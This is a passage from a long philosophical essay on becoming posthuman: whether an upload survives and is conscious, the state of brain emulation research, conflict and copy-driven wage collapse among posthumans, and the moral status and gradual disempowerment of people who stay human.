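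He uploads himself in an unusual way, by expanding his mind with artificial additions instead of having his neurons replaced. The additions grow until they fill hundreds of processors and his brain is only a small part of the whole, slowing down the rest. He and his wife Elena then lie holding hands in a hospital while their bodies die, and "He barely feels the transition." A functionalist may find this reassuring. But if the biological theorists are right, only his brain ever felt anything, even if it did little of the processing, and he died in the hospital without noticing.

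A few months later, he and Elena hold a second wedding and join their minds as closely as the two halves of one brain. Ngo now calls the couple "ze", a single person with two childhoods. This is Ruth's case in reverse. If the programmer and Elena are each identical to ze, then the programmer is Elena, which is absurd. Again, one can say that both continue in the merged mind without being identical to it. The story gives this view some support, since ze seems to remember both lives.

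Even so, they could lose something by merging that they would keep if they were copied. Ruth's two uploads can each follow her plans in their own way, but a merged mind has to reconcile two sets of plans. If he wanted to live by the sea and she wanted to live in the city, ze must settle on one or want both. Neither would also have the other to dance with or be surprised by, so a couple who merge out of love may lose the relationship they wanted to deepen.

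Ze later joins a *hivemind*, a group whose members exchange so much information that they think together while keeping their individual identities. When the group has to decide whether to settle other solar systems, it separates so that each original member can choose. "He" returns, alone in his mind for the first time in decades, and thinks with love of the cynical young man he used to be. Ngo's scene is a hopeful answer to Vinge's question of what fellow-feeling a vastly greater mind could have with the soul it started as.

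Ngo can bring the man back by changing a pronoun, but separating a real couple who had merged would be more difficult. Most of us would say that a watch taken apart and reassembled is the same watch, because its parts are the same. To separate a couple in this way, someone would have to know which parts belonged to whom, and after decades as one mind, many of their memories and habits would have belonged to both from the start. The more completely two people merge, the harder it would be to get either of them back, so anyone tempted to merge would be wise to start with something looser, like the hivemind.

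### What philosophers think

Most philosophers who have given an opinion doubt that a person would survive uploading. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey answered by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited. It asked whether a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, and whether they would survive a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. The table shows the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

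| Case | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading | 27.5 | 54.2 | 18.4 |
| Teletransporter | 35.2 | 40.1 | 24.8 |

Neither teletransportation nor uploading keeps the original brain, so someone who thinks survival requires it should answer "death" to both. The main difference is that only the teletransporter produces a living human being, so the extra pessimism about uploading may come largely from doubts that a computer could be conscious. In the same survey, only 39% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, while 27% rejected it.

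The comparison is rough, because 1,576 people answered the question about the teletransporter and only 1,017 answered the one about uploading, many of them after volunteering for extra questions. The short description of uploading also didn't say whether the replacement was sudden or gradual. Some who answered "death" might agree with Chalmers about gradual replacement.

### What scientists have mapped and emulated

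Nobody can yet upload a person. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an *emulation*, which also produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Someone who hopes to survive as an upload presumably wants an emulation. The table summarises their account of progress up to 2025.

| Animal | Wiring mapped down to the synapse | What models can do |
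|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | Reproduce basic behaviour in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain | Predict responses in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, but tracing and checking unfinished | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
| Mouse | About 1 mm³ of visual cortex | Imitate pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
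| Human | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | Test whether computers can run networks of nearly human size |

Researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. But a human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so mapping all of them at that price would cost more than $8 trillion.

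To make each of these maps, researchers fix a dead brain with chemicals and cut it into extremely thin slices. Research is therefore moving towards destructive uploading, which Chalmers would hesitate to undergo. Gradual uploading would require machines that could determine what each neuron does in a living brain. Researchers currently cannot record every neuron at once even in a worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that doing so in a whole mammalian brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

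It is also uncertain how much of a person a preserved brain retains. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, which good preservation might keep. But the median estimate of the chance that a brain could be successfully emulated from its preserved structure was about 40%. Wiring maps usually leave out most of the molecules that affect how strongly neurons influence one another, and nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs.

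In March 2026, Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his company, Eon Systems, had already uploaded an insect. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. It used a fly's wiring and a very simple model of how neurons fire to control a simulated body, and Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy".

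Many neuroscientists were unconvinced. The article *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the system seemed to have no model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which left it unclear how the brain could control the body. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had told the company not to make the claim without very good evidence.

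The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also steer a digital fly. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that the fly's own brain produces it.

Something similar happened that September, when hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games soon after the release of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replied that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one piece of music and made little use of what it saw.

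A better test would be to teach a fly to avoid a certain smell, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation avoided the smell too. Any fly can walk and groom itself, but only a trained fly would have that memory. Tests like this in larger and larger animals could show which biological details matter and whether an emulation can recover what an individual has learned. If computers could not reproduce some feature of neurons, that would also undermine Chalmers's argument about consciousness, at least for uploads that run on computers.

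A successful emulation would not settle Chalmers's two questions, whether an upload is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original. Suppose an emulated woman remembers her childhood, recognises her brother and says that she is conscious. A biological theorist would expect a good enough emulation to say so even if it felt nothing. If she is conscious, she will remember lying down in the clinic and feel sure that she survived, but so would a new person who began to exist that morning with the same memories.

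## Whether posthumans would escape conflict and competition

Even if uploading works, and a woman who undergoes it is conscious afterwards and is still the same person, how well her life goes will depend partly on her neighbours. She may have an excellent mind and all the time she wants, but her neighbours will have excellent minds too, and some of them will want things she hates or be able to make a million copies of themselves.

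### Conflict without poverty

Brian Tomasik (2017), an essayist who writes mainly about reducing suffering, thinks utopia is unlikely even if humanity survives and human values of some sort stay in control. One reason is that people have conflicting ideas of what a utopia is. Some disagreements are harmless because everybody can have what they like. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of pizza toppings. Nozick's framework of separate communities handles such disagreements well.

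Many people care about what others do with their share of resources. Suppose a nature lover wants to simulate a savannah with lions eating zebras. If the zebras can suffer, someone who cares about animals will object even if it happens in somebody else's world. People also disagree about whether a civilisation should fix its values permanently. Some would find that dystopian, while others fear that everything they care about would be lost if values were free to drift, and no civilisation can satisfy both.

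Tomasik also appeals to history. Democracy lets people remove tyrants, but money still buys influence and many voters know little. The internet spread knowledge, but also malware and echo chambers. He regards this pattern of things not living up to their promise as the strongest rough argument against utopia. The argument is weaker against a posthuman utopia than a human one, because human minds were involved in all of these failures and the proposal is to change those minds. The same reply applies to his observation that middle-class people in rich countries, who have everything they need, still bully and insult one another.

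Tomasik's argument about scarcity is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone's faults. Some desires have no limit. A hedonistic utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would like to turn as much matter as possible into happy minds, and he may be very kind. An egoist who liked having copies of himself could be just as insatiable. If he doubled their number every year, after about 73 years he would need all of the roughly 10^22 stars within reach to give each copy its own. Tomasik thinks the main way to prevent this would be through restrictions by a central government, which some people would not consider utopian.

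He doubts that any such government would be fair. Whoever holds the most power when human-level AI arrives will probably keep it, and he calls it a pipe dream to expect humanity to deliberately agree on a stable compromise that weighs everyone's wishes equally. The best he can imagine is an arrangement that most factions consider "not atrocious", which would fall far short of utopia but might still be a good outcome.

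### A narrow target

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that even a future whose inhabitants have no complaints could fall far short of what was possible. In an essay written with Fin Moorhouse, he describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who have no wars and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They might still own conscious digital minds as property, have a mistaken view of what makes a life good, or fill one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies, all without noticing that anything was wrong.

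One argument that a near-best future is a narrow target is that value may be a product of several factors. Suppose a future scores 70% on each of five things, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Averaging the scores would make it 70% as good as possible, but multiplying them would make it only about 17% as good (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Individual lives can work a little like this. A woman with a job she loves, a happy family and constant severe pain may be much worse off than an average would suggest.

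MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a version in which each of five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and only about one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. Only about 1.5% are worth even half that.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series, objects that the model doesn't allow negative factors, so it leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. It adds that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one, so the answer depends greatly on how finely we divide what matters. The factors are also unlikely to be independent, since a wise and decent society would probably do well on most of them at once. If all five always rose and fell together, about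 13% of futures would get at least halfway to the best, instead of 1.5%.

Whether the target is narrow also depends on how value adds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve. A future with exactly half that value is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. The table gives their verdicts on the main views.

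| How value adds up | Is a mostly great future a narrow target? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Without limit, in proportion to the resources used well | Yes | Filling the Milky Way would use only one of some 20 billion reachable galaxies, and most uses of a galaxy are far from the best |
| Up to a limit for the whole universe | Yes | The universe is so big that humanity's contribution would hardly bring it nearer the limit, so more is always better |
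| Up to a low limit on what humanity adds, counting good and bad separately | Yes | If one happy solar system gets halfway to the limit for good, one wretched one among 10^22 stars does comparable harm |
| Up to a low limit on what humanity adds, after subtracting bad from good | No | A modest surplus of good is enough |

They find the last view implausible, partly because it implies that a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad could turn a vast civilisation from no better than extinction into a near-best one. That result is odd, but so is saying that a hundred billion wonderfully happy people have achieved almost nothing. They admit that their own conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. In an online discussion of the series with Moorhouse, one commenter points out that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be wildly better than today's world, and its joys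 would be entirely real.

So the argument is only a minor problem for someone who hopes only for a good outcome. But some posthumans would probably believe that more is always better, and everyone else would have to share a universe with them. These posthumans would see a contented civilisation that left most galaxies alone as a terrible waste.

### Agreement, trade and threats

People might reach a good outcome even if it is a narrow target, because they can aim at it. The series considers whether nearly everyone might come to agree about what is good and want to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it, and think that becoming posthuman would make agreement harder, because the more people change, the further apart their values may end up. People with similar brains agree about health and money, which are useful for almost any purpose. If some stay human, some enhance their bodies,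 and others upload and redesign themselves in many different ways, they may agree on much less.

Self-interest might also lead to a good future without anyone aiming at it, much as trade has made the world richer. But the best experiences may be possible only for minds so strange that nobody alive today could become one and still be the same person. Selfish people would then have no reason to create such minds.

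The most promising route in the series is for some people to aim at what is good and trade with the rest. Suppose most people want a comfortable common-sense utopia, and a small group of total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works here because the groups want different things. It would help much less if two sects wanted to fill the same galaxies with temples to different gods.

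People who can bargain can also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover hands over her galaxies. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats and the rest for good things, the future would keep most of its value on the view that good and bad count equally (99 − 1 = 98). But if bad things count a hundred times as much, the future would be worse than nothing (99 − 100 = −1).

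MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be. This is a personal judgement, and someone could accept most of his reasoning and still reach a very different number. Trade would help little if one faction seized power first, or if a majority banned what minorities valued most.

### Minds that give up enjoyment

The series also mentions the danger that evolution might shape the future without anybody choosing it. Nick Bostrom had explored this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Much of what people value, including music, jokes and play, takes time and energy. Some of it may have survived among our ancestors because it showed potential mates and allies that a person had energy and brains to spare. Minds that could inspect one another directly wouldn't need such signals. Those that gave up these pleasures could put more time and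 energy into copying themselves, and might eventually make up nearly the whole population.

A small difference in growth rates is enough for one group to far outgrow another if it lasts. Suppose two groups of minds start at the same size. The first reinvests all its income and grows by 5% a year, while the second spends a tenth of its income on enjoyment and so grows by 4.5%. After a thousand years, the second group makes up less than 1% of the total.

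The happy minority would not be any poorer, because it would have been growing all that time. A society with secure property could contain a small, happy minority for ever. The minority would be in danger if growth slowed and the majority could outbid it for the energy it runs on, or simply take that energy.

Bostrom's second and worse possibility is that uploaded minds would replace parts of themselves with standard modules that did the same jobs, such as arithmetic or planning, more cheaply. Eventually, a mind might consist entirely of these modules and have no experience. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons does not rule this out, because it applies only when the new parts are organised as the old ones were, and these minds would change their organisation to save money. Whether they would lose consciousness depends on what produces it. If intelligent work requires experience, competition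 would preserve at least the experience needed for that work.

The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares this process with an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman in the 1960s. He put the genetic material of a virus in a test tube with everything it needed to copy itself. Because it no longer had to infect anything, shorter strands copied faster and took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from about 4,500 units to 218. The essay suggests that minds may likewise shed whatever technology makes unnecessary, and that those who refuse may be outcompeted. Unlike the virus, posthumans could notice what was happening and stop it, but they would have to act together.

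For this reason, Bostrom thought that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could reliably keep evolution on a good course. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a very powerful AI. A singleton could tax minds that gave up everything but work, and subsidise those that did not. But it could also permanently impose one faction's mistakes on everyone, so replacing competition with a singleton raises the problem of who rules.

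### An economy of copies

*Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a blog post, compares a later version of Bostrom's worry with the work of the economist Robin Hanson. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson tries to predict what would happen if people could run human brains on computers and nobody made a special effort to change the result. He calls these minds "ems", short for emulations. He tries to reassure readers about the ems' world, but the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that these efforts consistently backfire.

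The mechanism that lowers wages goes roughly like this.

1. A firm needs a lawyer. It can hire an em who is already an excellent lawyer, or pay for a new copy of her.
2. The copy has all her skill and training from the first moment, so it costs little more than the computer it runs on.
3. As long as lawyers earn more than that, somebody can gain by making another copy.
4. Each new copy competes with the others for work, which pushes wages down.
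5. Copying stops being worthwhile only when wages are close to the cost of running an em.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training an em divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for that kind of job. To use invented numbers, if hardware costs $10,000 a year, training costs $1 million a year for 100,000 copies, and competition requires another $500, the wage is $10,000 + $10 + $500 = $10,510. If hardware became cheaper, wages would fall.

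Talent would hardly raise anyone's pay. Brilliant lawyers earn a lot now because they are rare, but brilliant ems could be as common as mediocre ones. Firms would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

Thomas Malthus predicted in 1798 that wages would fall to subsistence whenever population could grow faster than output. Caplan argues on Econlib that this prediction has been a colossal failure for biological humans for centuries, but would hold for minds that people could copy like software. Human children take about twenty years to become workers, and richer parents have tended to have fewer children.

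Fast growth might not spare the ems from competition either. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects their economy to double at least once a month, but copying could increase their numbers just as fast. Growth also faces physical limits in the long run. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that technological progress may hold up human wages for a while but will probably slow down, and that investment can't create more land and energy.

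Ems on subsistence wages would not go hungry. They would mostly live in virtual reality, where a pleasant house might cost very little. But they would have hardly any free time, because an em has to pay for its computer even while it rests. An em whose wages were 50% above its running costs could take a third of its time off. If they were 1% above, it would get about fourteen minutes a day. Most ems would also be temporary copies, deleted after a short task. A clan of copies that didn't mind losing members would have an advantage over one whose members wanted to live.

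### What it would take to keep wages up

Hanson's result holds only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves and ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Caplan quotes both assumptions on Econlib.

The first condition is easy to satisfy. If 999 good lawyers out of 1,000 refuse to make copies of themselves, the remaining one can supply the whole market. Refusing therefore protects nobody unless almost everyone does it, and each lawyer who expects the others to refuse has more to gain by giving in.

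Organising would have to achieve more than a minimum wage, because people could still make copies that found no work and couldn't pay for their computers. An agreement would also need to limit copying, or require anyone who makes a copy to give it enough capital to live on. It would have to cover every country, because firms could move their computers. Hanson told Gizmodo that minimum wage laws could raise pay, but he expected them to hurt the places that passed them. Inspectors would have to find secret copies, which might run on any large computer. Lawmakers would also have to act quickly, because an economy that doubled every month would grow to 4,096 times its size in the year a law might take to pass.

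Enforcing limits on copying might be possible. Software might be easier to inspect than people, and a few companies might own nearly all the suitable computers at first. But controls strong enough to find every illegal copy would give the inspectors access to almost every mind, and ems might reasonably fear the inspectors as much as poverty.

### Editing envy and aggression

An optimist can reply that all this assumes minds too much like ours, since posthumans could remove the motives that make people quarrel. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups and is badly suited to powerful technology. They think we should look for biomedical ways to improve it, alongside moral education. Someone without envy would not mind coming second or having a neighbour who owned more, and someone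 who hated cruelty would not threaten to torture animals.

Posthumans might also be better at bargaining. Suppose two powers want the same 100 stars. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 stars by fighting. Each side can then expect to gain 50 − 10 = 40 stars from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40. Such a bargain usually exists, and the political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states still fight mainly because they have reasons to hide their true strength and cannot trust each other's promises. Posthumans might let each other examine their minds, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible.

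This is a good reason to expect fewer wars, but the peace may be unfair. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, war is worth 80 stars to it and nothing to its opponent. The stronger side can then demand at least 80, and the weaker side does better by accepting almost any share than by fighting. Unbreakable promises also make threats more believable, since a person could bind herself to carry one out.

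Editing everyone's motives to make them generous won't stop disagreements, because generous people can still want incompatible things. A utilitarian who wants to fill a galaxy with happy minds and an environmentalist who wants to leave it untouched can't both get what they want, even if neither is envious.

A community that removed its aggression first would be vulnerable to one that had kept it, so each would want proof that the other had made the same change. Even if everyone made it, a single person who later restored his old motives might do very well among neighbours who could no longer fight back. Posthumans could keep the ability to defend themselves and remove only the wish to attack, but people have always disagreed about which wars are defensive.

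### Who decides which motives to edit

If individuals choose for themselves, those who most need the treatment may be the least willing to have it. A man who enjoys dominating others is unlikely to see this as a fault. When wills conflict, Goertzel's rule favours whoever's choice would do more for happiness and growth. This would allow others to overrule the man, but someone would still have to judge whose choice would do more.

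If employers choose which people to copy as brain emulations ("ems"), they will choose workers who suit them. Caplan asks on Econlib why firms wouldn't mostly copy humble workaholics with little private life, who would serve without complaint. If buyers kept choosing the same few people out of billions, those people's motives would become normal among ems without anyone editing a brain. If Caplan is right, ems would be much less like the rest of us than Hanson supposes.

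Governments might remove aggression to make their subjects easier to govern, and they might count anger at injustice as aggression. Many groups have won fairer treatment by protesting and going on strike. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could design digital minds never to complain, and even to enjoy forms of servitude that might still be wrong. A society like that would have very little conflict, but it could still be unjust.

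It would help if people who proposed a psychological edit had to undergo it first, and if anyone who was edited could later reverse it. Neither rule is perfect, because a ruler with nobody to envy may willingly give up envy, and someone who has lost all her discontent will see no reason to restore it.

### What better minds would still have to settle

A mind can exist without spite, wounded pride or pleasure in humiliating people, so posthumans could be free of all three. The optimists are right on this point, and losing these traits might end a great deal of human misery.

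Other sources of conflict would affect any agents with finite resources and different aims, and more intelligence may help people manage these problems but doesn't remove them. If two agents each want every galaxy, at least one won't get what it wants. If one cares deeply about how the other lives, separate worlds won't satisfy them both. And if anyone is free to multiply, those who copy themselves fastest will end up setting the terms for everybody else unless someone has the power to stop them, in which case the others have to live with that power.

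Even identical minds can come into conflict. Ruth's two uploads had exactly the same values, and both wanted to go home to the same husband. Each copy of a selfish person cares about itself, so agreeing completely about what is worth having can make a quarrel worse. To avoid conflict altogether, minds would need to want the same outcome without caring who got what. Most of the people who now hope to become posthuman would not meet that condition, since they want a better life for themselves.

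These limits apply to minds in general, so they contradict the proposal's second premise, that the obstacles to utopia are specific to human minds. They do not necessarily rule out a good outcome. Neighbours can disagree about a fence for decades and both have good lives, provided that neither can destroy the other's home. Posthumans would need similar protection through firm restrictions on copying and threats, along with some safeguard against whoever enforced them. They would find it much easier to agree on these rules before any of them had made vast numbers of copies of themselves.

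## What would happen to people who stay human

Rules that keep the peace among posthumans might do nothing for people who stay human. Suppose half of a town becomes posthuman over twenty years, and the other half prefers to live and die as people always have. Those who stay human will need the posthumans to believe that ordinary people still count, and will need some protection in case the posthumans stop believing it. It also matters how many of the posthumans really wanted to change, and how many changed because their neighbours had.

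### Could posthumans count for more than we do?

Most people think that a sheep matters in its own right but that a person matters more. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could matter more than a person. On the *threshold view*, a being either has the capacities that make it a person or lacks them, and all persons count equally, so a brilliant judge has no greater right to life than a neighbour who can barely follow an argument. On the *graded view*, greater capacities bring greater moral status, so posthumans might outrank us much as we outrank sheep.

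Allen Buchanan defends the threshold view in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). According to *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), David DeGrazia's reply to Buchanan and other critics, Buchanan considers accountability for reasons the decisive capacity. Persons can justify what they do and ask others to do the same. If technology strengthened this capacity, Buchanan says, the result would presumably be an enhanced person, not a being of higher moral status. He grants that there might be a higher threshold we are failing to imagine, but he finds the idea unconvincing until someone describes it. He still held this view in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2012). *Transhumanism and Moral Equality* likewise argues that anyone who counts as a person now will still count as one, however far others enhance themselves.

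Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that there probably is a moral rank above personhood. He compares personhood to the intermediate class at a Spanish school. A placement test puts everyone within a certain range into that class, even those who only just qualify, but there is still an advanced class for people who know much more. Perhaps all the people we have met count equally because they fall within one range. If so, we can't infer from their equality how beings far outside that range would count. Many philosophers already recognise three ranks: rocks, which don't matter at all, animals that can feel, and persons. Agar thinks our rank is unlikely to be the highest, since there is no limit to how well a being could reason.

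He also argues that we can't describe the fourth rank because, if we really understood the kind of reasoning that qualified a being for it, we could do that reasoning and would qualify ourselves. He recommends deferring to sincere beings who reason better than we do. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do.

The mathematicians, however, gain nothing if he believes them, whereas posthumans who claimed to matter more than us would be judging their own case. They could be sincere and still wrong, as many slave owners were. Humans have the same conflict of interest when they rank themselves at the top. The three ranks are also weak evidence for a fourth. A sheep ranks above a rock because it can feel, and a person ranks above a sheep because she can answer for what she does. Each step depends on a new kind of capacity, so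 a posthuman might need a new capacity, not just better reasoning, to rank above us, and nobody knows whether one exists.

If Agar is right, people who stay human could lose heavily even if posthumans never abuse their power. It can be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town, and if posthumans mattered more morally, humans would be the obvious ones to send in. Such emergencies are rare, but we also sacrifice animals just to benefit ourselves. Scientists carry out lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and no hospital would then treat a monkey with Parkinson's disease before a human patient. Posthumans might be entitled to use us in the same way, and as their close relatives we would make good test subjects. We have no duty to create beings with such strong claims on us, so Agar concludes that we shouldn't risk creating them.

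Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that people often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that posthumans would never mistreat us. We should therefore compare our future with the lives animals would have if people treated them only as morality allows. If morality requires generous compensation for the harm we do them, those animals might be no worse off because we exist.

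Douglas adds that even uncompensated harm to humans might be justified, because posthuman lives could be very good. This is little comfort to people who stay human, since they would still be harmed. He also notes that it would be harder to justify sacrificing people who became posthuman and survived the change. So if Agar is right about status, everyone has a new reason to become posthuman, which is to avoid having the lower status.

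Equal moral status might protect people who stay human less than its defenders hope. Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, describes a model of DeGrazia's on which all sentient beings have the same status, but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests. On this view, we should normally save a human before a dog because of the human's interests, not because the human has higher status. By the same reasoning, a posthuman with ten thousand good years ahead might have a better claim to the last place in a lifeboat than a fifty-year-old woman. But one could also argue that a being who can repair itself or keep a spare copy is less vulnerable than we are and needs the place less.

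*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that humans and posthumans can both have dignity. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people already have in very different amounts. He is answering the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who warned that it would be dangerous to deny that humans have a special status. Bostrom sees no reason to think that respecting posthumans would leave less respect for infants, disabled people or the unenhanced. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, women and people who aren't white without taking it away from anyone else.

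He seems right about respect, but people who stay human could still lose power. When women got the vote, men kept their dignity, but each man's vote counted for about half as much as before.

### Protection from people who no longer need you

Some bioethicists fear that posthumans would enslave or kill ordinary people, or that ordinary people would attack first. Bostrom quotes three of them, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who want to treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. He replies that laws already protect the weak from the strong, and that enhanced people would probably vary so much that they would overlap with everyone else. The tallest 90% of the population don't enslave the shortest 10%, though in principle they could.

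Tall people have good reasons to leave short people alone, since they have short relatives and benefit from the work that short people do. Posthumans would have unaugmented relatives too, at least at first, but they might not need anyone's work. Bostrom also makes an exception for beings so capable that one of them, or a small group, could take over the planet. He says that whoever creates such a being must make sure it has humane inclinations. He considered this case remote in 2005 and set it aside, but a singularity might produce such beings.

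People could also lose their protection without anyone attacking them. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen with AI systems. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and much of culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This gives ordinary people some power over institutions even where their legal rights are weak, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If machines can do the work better and more cheaply, each institution has a reason to use them, and any that refuses may fall behind its rivals. People may keep their votes, but institutions can ignore them with much less risk. The losses also reinforce one another, since those who profit from automation can spend the money on influencing laws and opinions.

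Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what might happen to people who stay human. A ruler who gets his revenue from oil doesn't depend on his subjects' work, and many such rulers have treated their subjects badly. Norway has treated its people very well, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. So it probably helps to have good institutions before the money arrives.

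Most of this argument about AI systems also applies to enhanced people. A bank that could hire posthumans would need ordinary clerks no more than a bank that could buy machines. Enhanced people would be harder to restrain than machines in one respect. A government could refuse to give machines votes or property, but enhanced people would already have both, and taking these away would be unjust.

In other respects, enhanced people would be less of a threat than AI systems. They would remember being ordinary, and many would love somebody who still was. But this affection would weaken over time, because a posthuman may live for centuries after his unaugmented mother dies, among people who never met her. Ordinary people could also join the enhanced, whereas they can't become AI systems unless uploading works. This makes their loss of power less final, but it is also a reason for them to give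 in.

Becoming posthuman might not restore anyone's power for long. Roden observes that cities and financial markets currently depend on biological humans much as an animal depends on its vital organs, but he doesn't assume that this will last. He mentions Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which a system called Economics 2.0 allocates resources too fast for anyone with a personal stream of consciousness to keep up. The enhanced characters become as redundant as the ordinary ones. If this happened, people who gave up being human to stay useful would become redundant anyway.

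People who owned land or shares could live comfortably without being useful, but their position might get worse even as they got richer. Suppose an unaugmented woman's income rises by 2% a year, while posthumans who want sites for computers push up the price of land by 6% a year. After 50 years her income is 2.7 times what it was, but she can afford only about a seventh as much land. She may have better food and medicine than ever and still be unable to afford land for her grandchildren to live on. Agar says that ordinary people's hopes would depend on an abundance great enough to satisfy everyone's interests at once.

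### How an option becomes a necessity

Becoming posthuman could turn from an option into a necessity, much as owning a car has for many people. Nobody forced people to buy cars, but as more people drove, shops moved to the edge of town and bus companies cut their routes. In many places it is now hard to buy groceries without a car.

People who stay human would probably feel the effects first at work. *Moral Enhancement* mentions the common worry that a person who makes herself more intelligent will out-compete the unenhanced for jobs, or discriminate against them. An architect who takes a year to design a hospital will get few clients if her rivals can do it in an afternoon. This would matter less if the state paid her a good income, but she might still miss being an architect.

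Institutions would also adapt to faster minds. Buchanan made a similar point about disability in the 1990s by comparing society to a card game. If a family decides to play bridge, the youngest children can't join in, although nothing about the children has changed. Posthumans might write contracts that no unaugmented person could read in a lifetime, or hold elections after a one-week campaign that felt to them like ten years. These institutions would suit the posthuman majority. Unaugmented people could ask for simpler ones, or for a helper to act on their behalf, but simpler institutions would bore the majority, and relying on a helper would require a great deal of trust.

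The strongest pressure to convert might come from family. A man whose wife and children have become posthuman may be free to stay human, but he will be the only one in the family who can't follow their conversations. Parents would also have to decide for children too young to choose. A couple who wanted their daughter to stay human until she was eighteen might find that no good school would take her.

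The number of people who convert would be a poor guide to how many wanted to. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how this can happen with riots, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose that in a village of 100, one man will convert whatever anyone else does, a second will convert once one other person has, a third once two have, and so on. Everybody ends up posthuman, although 99 of them would have stayed human if all their neighbours had. But if the second villager is slightly more stubborn and waits until two others have converted, only the first man converts.

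Pressure to adapt to society doesn't always wrong people. Anyone who can't read has a hard time in a modern city, and few of us regret that nearly everybody has to learn. But learning to read leaves a person's other attachments mostly unchanged, and nobody wonders whether she will survive it. If becoming posthuman might end a person, or take away what she loves most, her choice is free only if she could also live decently as a human.

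In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala doubts that human nature will survive. He thinks it has lasted only because we can't merge our minds, rewrite our desires or copy our best workers. Cooking, jokes, hospitality and mourning developed under these constraints. He expects that as technology removes them, people who drop such habits will outcompete those who keep them.

He also describes a temptation that would draw people away from being human even without competition. Someone who can edit her own feelings has a bad day and makes herself slightly happier. Permanent bliss then seems a little less strange, so she makes another small change. Anyone who wants to stay human has to keep refusing such changes. If each unaugmented adult had a 1% chance of giving in each year, about 45% of them would have converted after 60 years, even without outside pressure.

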